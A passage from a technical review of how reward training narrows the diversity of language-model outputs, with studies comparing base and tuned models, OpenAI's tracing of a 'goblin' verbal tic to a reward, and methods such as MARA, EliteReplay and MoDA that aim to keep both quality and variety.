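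Neither paper has a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. The comparison involved 22 chatbots and 102 people, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). This is better evidence of unusual uniformity than a similarity score alone, though it concerns short verbal tasks.

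### Chatbots compared with a web search

Similarity scores can miss differences in content. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 to one that denies it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore counted factual claims. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall and K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other.

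The diversity score is the effective number of different claims, a measure of the same kind as the Vendi score. Finding the rare claims of a more varied source takes a larger sample, so the researchers reduced the samples until each covered about the same share of its source's claims. They could not fully do this for the web search, so its score is a lower bound.

The baseline was the text of up to 40 Google results per topic. It scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), which publicised the study, restates this as GPT-5 being at least 18.7% less varied than Google. By the study's averages, GPT-5 is 16% less varied.

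Giving models passages from web pages increased the range of claims they made. Small models also made a wider range of claims than large ones. However, the score counts an invented fact as much as a true one, so some of the small models' extra variety may be mistakes.

### Are newer models more varied?

Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally made a wider range of claims, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which was released a year earlier. When the researchers applied Jiang and colleagues' similarity measure to the same responses, most of the general improvement disappeared, although GPT-5 still scored as more varied than GPT-4o.

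Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found a trend in the opposite direction. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models. On a task that involved thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

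The two results can both be true. Each model could learn to give more facts about the Berlin Wall while different companies' models came to suggest the same uses for a brick. The decline in the creative task is hard to interpret because Patel and colleagues turned each list of uses into a single embedding, so lists with a similar length and layout might score as more alike even if the ideas had not converged.

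### People who write with chatbots

If many people take suggestions from similar chatbots, their work may become more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. On average, the work of those who used AI was slightly more uniform. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time.

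The effect was stronger when people proposed ideas for a defined problem than when the task was very open. A few studies suggest that it persists after people stop using the tool, but there are too few to be sure. Seeing any set of examples can narrow people's ideas, so these experiments do not show that reward training increases the narrowing caused by chatbots' suggestions.

### Why outputs alone do not reveal the cause

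Two chatbots can give the same answer because their developers trained them on the same web pages. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, so a model could learn it without any reward. One model may also have learned from another's outputs and so acquired the other's habits, whatever their origin. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 during supervised fine-tuning.

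A company may also add a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Changing the prompt can alter diversity without any training. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

Sampling settings also affect output diversity. Jiang and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which can make a likely word certain. If a model gives "river" a probability of 92%, ordinary sampling would produce a different word in about four of 50 answers, but with this threshold all 50 would use "river".

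Random drift during training can make a model repeat itself, but different models should then often settle on different answers. Agreement between models from different companies suggests something they share, such as data, teacher models or similar preferences among annotators. Drift could also produce this agreement by strengthening a preference the base models already had in common.

Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that reward models contribute to low output diversity. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model that scores equally good answers differently would push a policy towards one of them. But the correlation between any two imperfect sets of ratings tends to fall when the answers differ less in quality, so the drop alone does not show that reward models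 have a special weakness.

### When the base model is available

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four versions fine-tuned from it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, so differences in pretraining can't explain differences in their output. Three of the versions came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe whose developers released checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

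The researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The fine-tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so fine-tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. When the researchers raised the temperature of the smaller fine-tuned models until their token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, their numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's.

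When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the fine-tuned models most often gave a list with no repeats. A random process would produce such a list only about once in 650 tries. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a random process would.

In another test, the models played rock paper scissors and a game of hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and chose the best reply to their likeliest move. Unpredictable players do best against such an opponent. For the larger models, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost was:

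| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

Both SFT and DPO made the larger Tulu model more predictable, while the last training stage had little effect. The Olmo 3 Instruct models lost diversity in a similar way. Only the fine-tuned models received a chat template, which may account for some of the difference between them and the base models.

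West and Potts also held contests between short poems by the base model, the final Tulu model and Llama-Instruct, all with 70 billion parameters. On each of four subjects, people compared 15 poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem every time but never the most pleasant one, and people's preferences followed pleasantness more closely than originality. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with the word "Softly", whereas the base model's five had different openings. Judging models by their best poem favours one with uneven output, and the base model's typical poem ranked low for preference.

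In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied overused words by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The tuning included both SFT and DPO, so the comparison could not show which caused the increase.

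They then tested whether people prefer such words. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts similar in content and length, one of which contained more of the words that tuning had made common. In 4,039 choices, they picked that version 52.4% of the time. Even with this slight preference, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce the preferred version 2.6 times as often as the other if the two started out equally likely. Typicality bias does not readily explain the preference, because many of these words were rare in the base model's text.

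### How OpenAI traced a habit to a reward

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the context requires. Developers can investigate the cause of a tic more directly than outsiders because they have the reward scores and training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation.

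After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. The increase did not seem serious until GPT-5.4, when they became much more common.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

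The system prompt alone could have caused this, so OpenAI examined outputs from reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. According to OpenAI, reward training made the words more common in the model's outputs, and developers then reused some of those outputs as SFT examples. A later model could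 therefore learn the habit by imitation.

This is stronger evidence of a reward's influence than a count of words in finished answers. But OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward, so the size of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress it. Someone who tested only Codex's answers could therefore have underestimated what the model had learned.

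## Trials of methods that aim to keep both reward and diversity

Each explanation for lost diversity suggests a remedy, so testing the remedy also tests the explanation. For example, if diversity falls because the objective has too narrow an optimum, an objective with a broader optimum should help. A model that has learned less will usually be more diverse, so the useful trials report quality and diversity together, and compare the new method with ordinary reward training and with the model before training.

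### Making good answers equally likely

Under the KL-regularised objective, the optimal policy gives output y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Two outputs y and z are therefore equally likely at the optimum when

r(y) + β · log π_ref(y) = r(z) + β · log π_ref(z)

GX-Chen and colleagues solve this for r(y) and use the result as a new reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), applies it to every sampled output whose original reward R reaches a threshold:

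R_new(y) = R(z) + β · log[ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

The anchor z is the good output in the batch to which the reference model assigns the highest probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their original reward. With the new reward, π_ref(y) · exp(R_new(y)/β) equals π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β) for every good y, so the optimal policy gives all good outputs the same probability, regardless of how common they were before training.

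In the earlier example, two correct answers had reference probabilities of 60% and 30%. At β = 0.1, raising the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1 + 0.1 · ln 2, or 1.069, moves the optimum from a 2:1 split to an even one.

On the task of writing 1 or 2, nearly all ordinary runs ended with the model writing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and earned the same reward. This supports the view that the loss of diversity was partly due to the optimum of the ordinary objective.

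The results were less clear when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. They scored quality with a different reward model and used three measures of diversity, including the number of functionally distinct answers:

| Model | Quality | N-gram diversity (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
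| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved quality and made the wording more varied, but it did not restore the semantic diversity that training had removed. The number of distinct answers rose from 4.0 to 4.6, which is suggestive but not conclusive, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.25.

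One likely reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. In the earlier example, where one joke has a single wording and another has 30, a model that made all 31 texts equally likely would tell the second joke 97% of the time. A trial on models that design drug molecules gave a similar result: MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they did not cover more kinds of structure. The inverse-probability rewards of Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by equalising the probabilities of outcomes, provided that a program can recognise those outcomes.

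### Weighting entropy separately

The KL penalty combines two quantities. It equals the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is high when the policy writes things the reference model finds improbable, minus the policy's own entropy H(π). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own weight:

J = E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

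If α equals β, this is the usual objective. Otherwise the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

which is the usual optimum raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole outputs. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model finds them equally likely. At β = 0.1, the usual optimum favours A by 4¹⁰, about a million to one. Setting α to 0.2 reduces this to about a thousand to one, and setting it to 1 gives the four to one of the original preferences.

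Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preference pairs with a modified DPO loss. They compared the resulting model with DPO models sampled at raised token temperatures, using every pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Their method gave a better combination of quality and diversity in all nine pairings. In six of them, it also beat DPO sampled with three common rules for discarding unlikely tokens.

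Quality still fell as α rose. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a raised temperature. The new method therefore loses some quality as it adds diversity, but less than raising the token temperature does for the same gain in diversity.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that some exaggeration of majority preferences is useful because labels are noisy. In the chat dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each rater would choose the worse answer about a quarter of the time, and a policy that matched their choices exactly would do the same.

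The theory doesn't fully explain why the method produced readable text at high settings. If 100 good texts shared 99% of the probability and a million garbled ones shared the other 1%, a whole-output temperature of 2 would raise the garbled texts' share to 91%. The trained model probably avoided this because its loss compares only the two answers in each pair, both of which are readable, so training never pushed it towards the garbled texts.

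### Rehearsing old solutions

Other methods change or replace the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) notes that loosening the penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is known for covering every mode because of cases where the model is too simple for its data. If one bell curve has to fit two peaks, the reversed direction stretches the curve across both, while the usual direction settles on one. A flexible model can fit both peaks with either direction. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also argues that neither direction prevents collapse, because large rewards can overwhelm the reversed penalty.

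Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) appear to disagree, reporting in *The Choice of Divergence* that the reversed penalty preserves diversity, but their method does more than reverse the penalty. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model. They put the questions it almost always gets right into a separate set, where the policy receives no reward and only learns to match the original model's correct answers. They train on all other questions using the GRPO objective with no KL penalty.

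On the easy questions, the reversed KL loss is −log π_θ(y) plus a constant, where y is a stored correct answer, so minimising it is SFT on the model's own earlier correct answers. No reward term opposes this loss, so it pulls the policy towards the original spread of correct answers, and the result doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. A second version of the method uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically.

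Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on a benchmark called BIRD. They then tested it on BIRD, on the different databases of a benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics, with these results in percent:

| Training | BIRD, one greedy answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
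| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Rehearsal, reversed KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Rehearsal, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, the reversed KL did no better at pass@16 than the usual penalty, and every trained model scored below the original. The clear gains were on Spider and mathematics, so rehearsal mainly stopped the model from forgetting skills that the training did not use.

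More rehearsal preserved more diversity, but too much reduced accuracy. When Li and colleagues used every question for both rehearsal and reward, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the original model's 75.0%, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's. Rehearsing only the 8% of questions that the model had answered correctly in all eight attempts beat GRPO on both measures, with single-answer accuracy of 61.4% and pass@16 of 73.5%.

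Most samples from the original model use its common methods, so rehearsing those samples may not preserve its rare methods. In *ELITEREPLAY*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) therefore search for varied solutions before training. For each question, they keep an archive with one slot for each combination of general approach and query structure. They repeatedly prompt the original model to solve the question by a named approach, preferably one not yet in the archive. A correct solution fills an empty slot or replaces a longer solution in the same slot.

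Training then combines GRPO with imitation of the archive:

L = 0.95 · L_GRPO + 0.05 · L_replay

Here L_replay is the average negative log-probability per token of archived solutions. The policy is given only the original question, without the request for a particular approach that the original model received. It therefore learns to produce those solutions without being asked for a particular approach.

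To measure the effect, Moussa and colleagues count different correct strategies among k samples, using the structure of each query to tell strategies apart. If c_s of n samples are correct and use strategy s, the expected number is

U@k = Σ_s [ 1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k) ]

Qwen3.5-4B-Base was trained on 5,000 BIRD questions, archives were built for 1,000 of them, and 128 samples were drawn per test question. When k equals n, a strategy that appears once counts as much as one that appears a hundred times, so U@128 measures how many strategies the model still uses, but not how evenly it uses them.

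All the trained models roughly doubled the original model's pass@1 on BIRD, from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. Pass@128 was 73.6% for the original model, 68% to 69% for GRPO and for rehearsal with the reversed KL, and 74.8% for EliteReplay. MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard questions, reached 73.7%. But MaxRL found only 6.2 correct strategies per question, compared with 9.1 for EliteReplay, a difference that pass@128 barely reflects.

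EliteReplay kept 62% of the original model's correct strategies on BIRD, compared with 34% to 39% for the other methods. On MATH-500 it raised pass@1 from 28.3% to 35.5%, although its training included no mathematics. It therefore improved on GRPO in both quality and diversity, but it still lost some of the original model's diversity. On questions with two valid readings, 128 samples covered both 37.0% of the time before training, 27.0% after EliteReplay and 14.2% after the best alternative.

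The result suggests that the choice of solutions to rehearse matters more than the direction of the KL divergence. But the comparison doesn't isolate that choice, because the reversed-KL method rehearses only easy questions and EliteReplay isn't limited to them. Moussa and colleagues also found that the other methods sometimes settled on a strategy that the original model had rarely used. The optimal policy for equal rewards would not settle on such a strategy, but random drift during training could lead to one.

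### Rewarding rare answers

Training a model on some questions can reduce the diversity of its answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compared the answers a model gave during GRPO training with the same number of samples from the original model. On questions it had not yet solved during training, the GRPO-trained model gave fewer distinct answers than the original. Such questions give GRPO no reward signal, so updates for other questions must have reduced the diversity.

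To counter this, the same study gives each final answer a a bonus that shrinks with N, the number of times it has come up for that question:

bonus(x, a) = min( 1, 1/√N(x, a) )

The bonus shrinks as an answer recurs, so an answer that has come up 100 times receives only 0.1. This bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their test scores, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus can turn it into a penalty for repeated answers. If the constant is 0.5, the penalty begins once an answer has come up more than four times. Llama and Qwen models trained with this change outperformed those trained with GRPO at nearly every k up to 32, averaged over four mathematics test sets and three training runs.

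A second version penalises answers that repeat within the current batch. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the number of different final answers in eight samples from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions but left it at 2.3 on solved ones, so the added variety was mostly among wrong answers. That variety is useful when searching for a solution. However, a mathematics problem usually has only one correct final answer, so neither version directly rewards a new method of reaching it.

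Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, treat correct and incorrect outputs differently. They change the GRPO advantage to

A_new = A − γ_p · log π_old(y|x), if y is correct

A_new = A + γ_n · log π_old(y|x), if y is wrong

Log-probabilities are negative, so the less likely an output is, the more it gains if correct and loses if wrong. With γ_p = 0.03, correct outputs with log-probabilities of −20 and −60 gain 0.6 and 1.8 respectively. Longer outputs usually have lower log-probabilities, so the formula as written also favours long correct answers and penalises long wrong ones.

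The theoretical version of the method, which uses the reference model's probabilities, is closely related to MARA. The optimal probability of a correct output y is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 − γ_p/β). When γ_p equals β, the exponent is zero and all correct outputs are equally likely, as in MARA. Smaller values of γ_p only reduce the imbalance. Gai and colleagues state a theorem that their method gives more diversity than a general entropy bonus, but the printed inequality means the opposite under their own definition, apparently because of a sign error.

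In mathematics, the method raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. It also did better than the original model with very large numbers of samples:

| Difference from the original model, in points | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | −3.8 |
| Differential smoothing | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +1.6 |

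In this comparison GRPO was slightly ahead at k = 64, so the method is not better at every k. But it raised both single-answer accuracy and the chance of success over thousands of attempts, which is good evidence that the two need not conflict.

A general entropy bonus had less consistent effects. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must find a calculation that gives a set result, problems had 15.7 correct solutions on average and the bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4%. On logic puzzles with 1.5 solutions on average, it lowered pass@8 by 9.0%. Mathematics problems and an easier version of Countdown fell in between. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because spreading probability helps only if enough of it goes to correct solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit, discussed earlier, is another indirect way to preserve entropy.

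### Rewarding differences between answers

For open-ended tasks, developers can reward an answer for being unlike the others in its group. Adding a diversity score to a quality score is risky because a nonsensical answer can score highly by being unusual. DARLING, a method from 2025, multiplies the two scores, so an answer with a quality of 0 and a diversity of 1 gets 0 rather than 1. Lanchantin and colleagues' diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen, with a rare, high-quality answer as the preferred one and a common, low-quality answer as the rejected one.

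*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested both methods alongside a new one, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA). MoDA adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt and samples one answer from each of six numbered roles. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. An answer's reward is

r = λ_q · quality + λ_d · g · d − penalties

where d is half the cosine distance to the most similar answer from another role. The gate g is 1 if the answer passes a quality threshold based on five answers from the original model, and 0 if it does not. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting.

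Basing the diversity reward on each answer's distance from its nearest neighbour prevents one outlier from raising the reward for duplicates. If five of six answers are identical and the sixth is unrelated, the average distance over all pairs is a third of its maximum, but the five duplicates earn no diversity reward because each has an identical neighbour.

The main test trained Qwen3-8B and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. The diversity scores are averages over two sets of open-ended requests and two tasks in scientific ideas:

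| Method | Accuracy on seven general tests | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 0.164 | 2.0 |
| DARLING, with its own data recipe | 62.7% | 0.229 | 2.5 |
| DARLING, with MoDA's data | 57.9% | 0.312 | 3.1 |
| DivPO | 66.2% | 0.271 | 2.8 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 0.419 | 3.9 |

Here DARLING increased diversity with little or no loss of performance on one dataset and a clear loss on the other. DivPO improved both scores, but when the model reasoned before answering, DivPO increased diversity somewhat and lowered accuracy by four points. Developers may not find the best settings for the rival methods they test, so these results are better evidence that the trade-offs exist than of how the methods rank.

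MoDA's accuracy tests used the model without roles, while its diversity tests used it with roles, so the table doesn't show that the varied answers were themselves better. Most of the accuracy gain came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. NoveltyBench scores the quality of open-ended answers directly. Without reasoning, MoDA increased both diversity and this quality score, which rose from 4.58 to 5.47. With reasoning, diversity, measured by embedding distance, tripled from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

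The distance score can miss flaws in a more varied set of answers. When asked for a book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA gave six different titles, but some fit the request less well and four resembled one another (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

The trials with parts of the method removed support using a quality gate. Training for diversity alone gave the most varied answers, but accuracy with role prompts fell sharply. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together without a gate either raised diversity modestly or reduced accuracy, depending on the weights. Training for quality alone left the model less diverse than the untrained model given the role prompts. These trials don't establish whether diversity rewards work in speech, where developers have used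 one without testing its separate effect.

### Recovering variety after training

Methods applied during generation take less compute than retraining because they leave the model unchanged. The simplest is to raise the token temperature, but this varies the wording more easily than the ideas. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At the normal temperature, the model kept using the same name for the doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but many contained strings that were not words.

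Changing the prompt can work better. Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each. A model that always gives the same answer when asked for one may still write a varied list, because repeating one item would be an unusual response to the request. A program can then draw an answer from the list using the stated probabilities. But a varied list may not be a fair sample of the possible answers, as West and Potts's tests with lists of random numbers showed.

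Another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string and use it as a source of randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* found that it raised Qwen3-8B's average embedding distance from 0.174 to 0.230 when the model reasoned first, with general accuracy about the same. But quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 0.46. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 18 different shades with ordinary sampling, 16 with this method and 40 after MoDA training.

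The paper concludes that methods used during generation only partly reverse the loss of diversity, and that training has to change. Its figures support the first claim. After MoDA training, embedding distance was 77% higher than when the model received the same role prompts without that training. The role prompts alone still produced more variety than ordinary sampling, so some of the missing answers were available without retraining.

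If an answer has become extremely improbable in every context, no prompt can recover it, but repeated sampling from one prompt cannot show that this has happened. Moussa and colleagues' search with named approaches, run on a model before training, filled more than twice as many archive slots as ordinary sampling. Running the same search after GRPO would show how many of its lost strategies the model can still produce when prompted.
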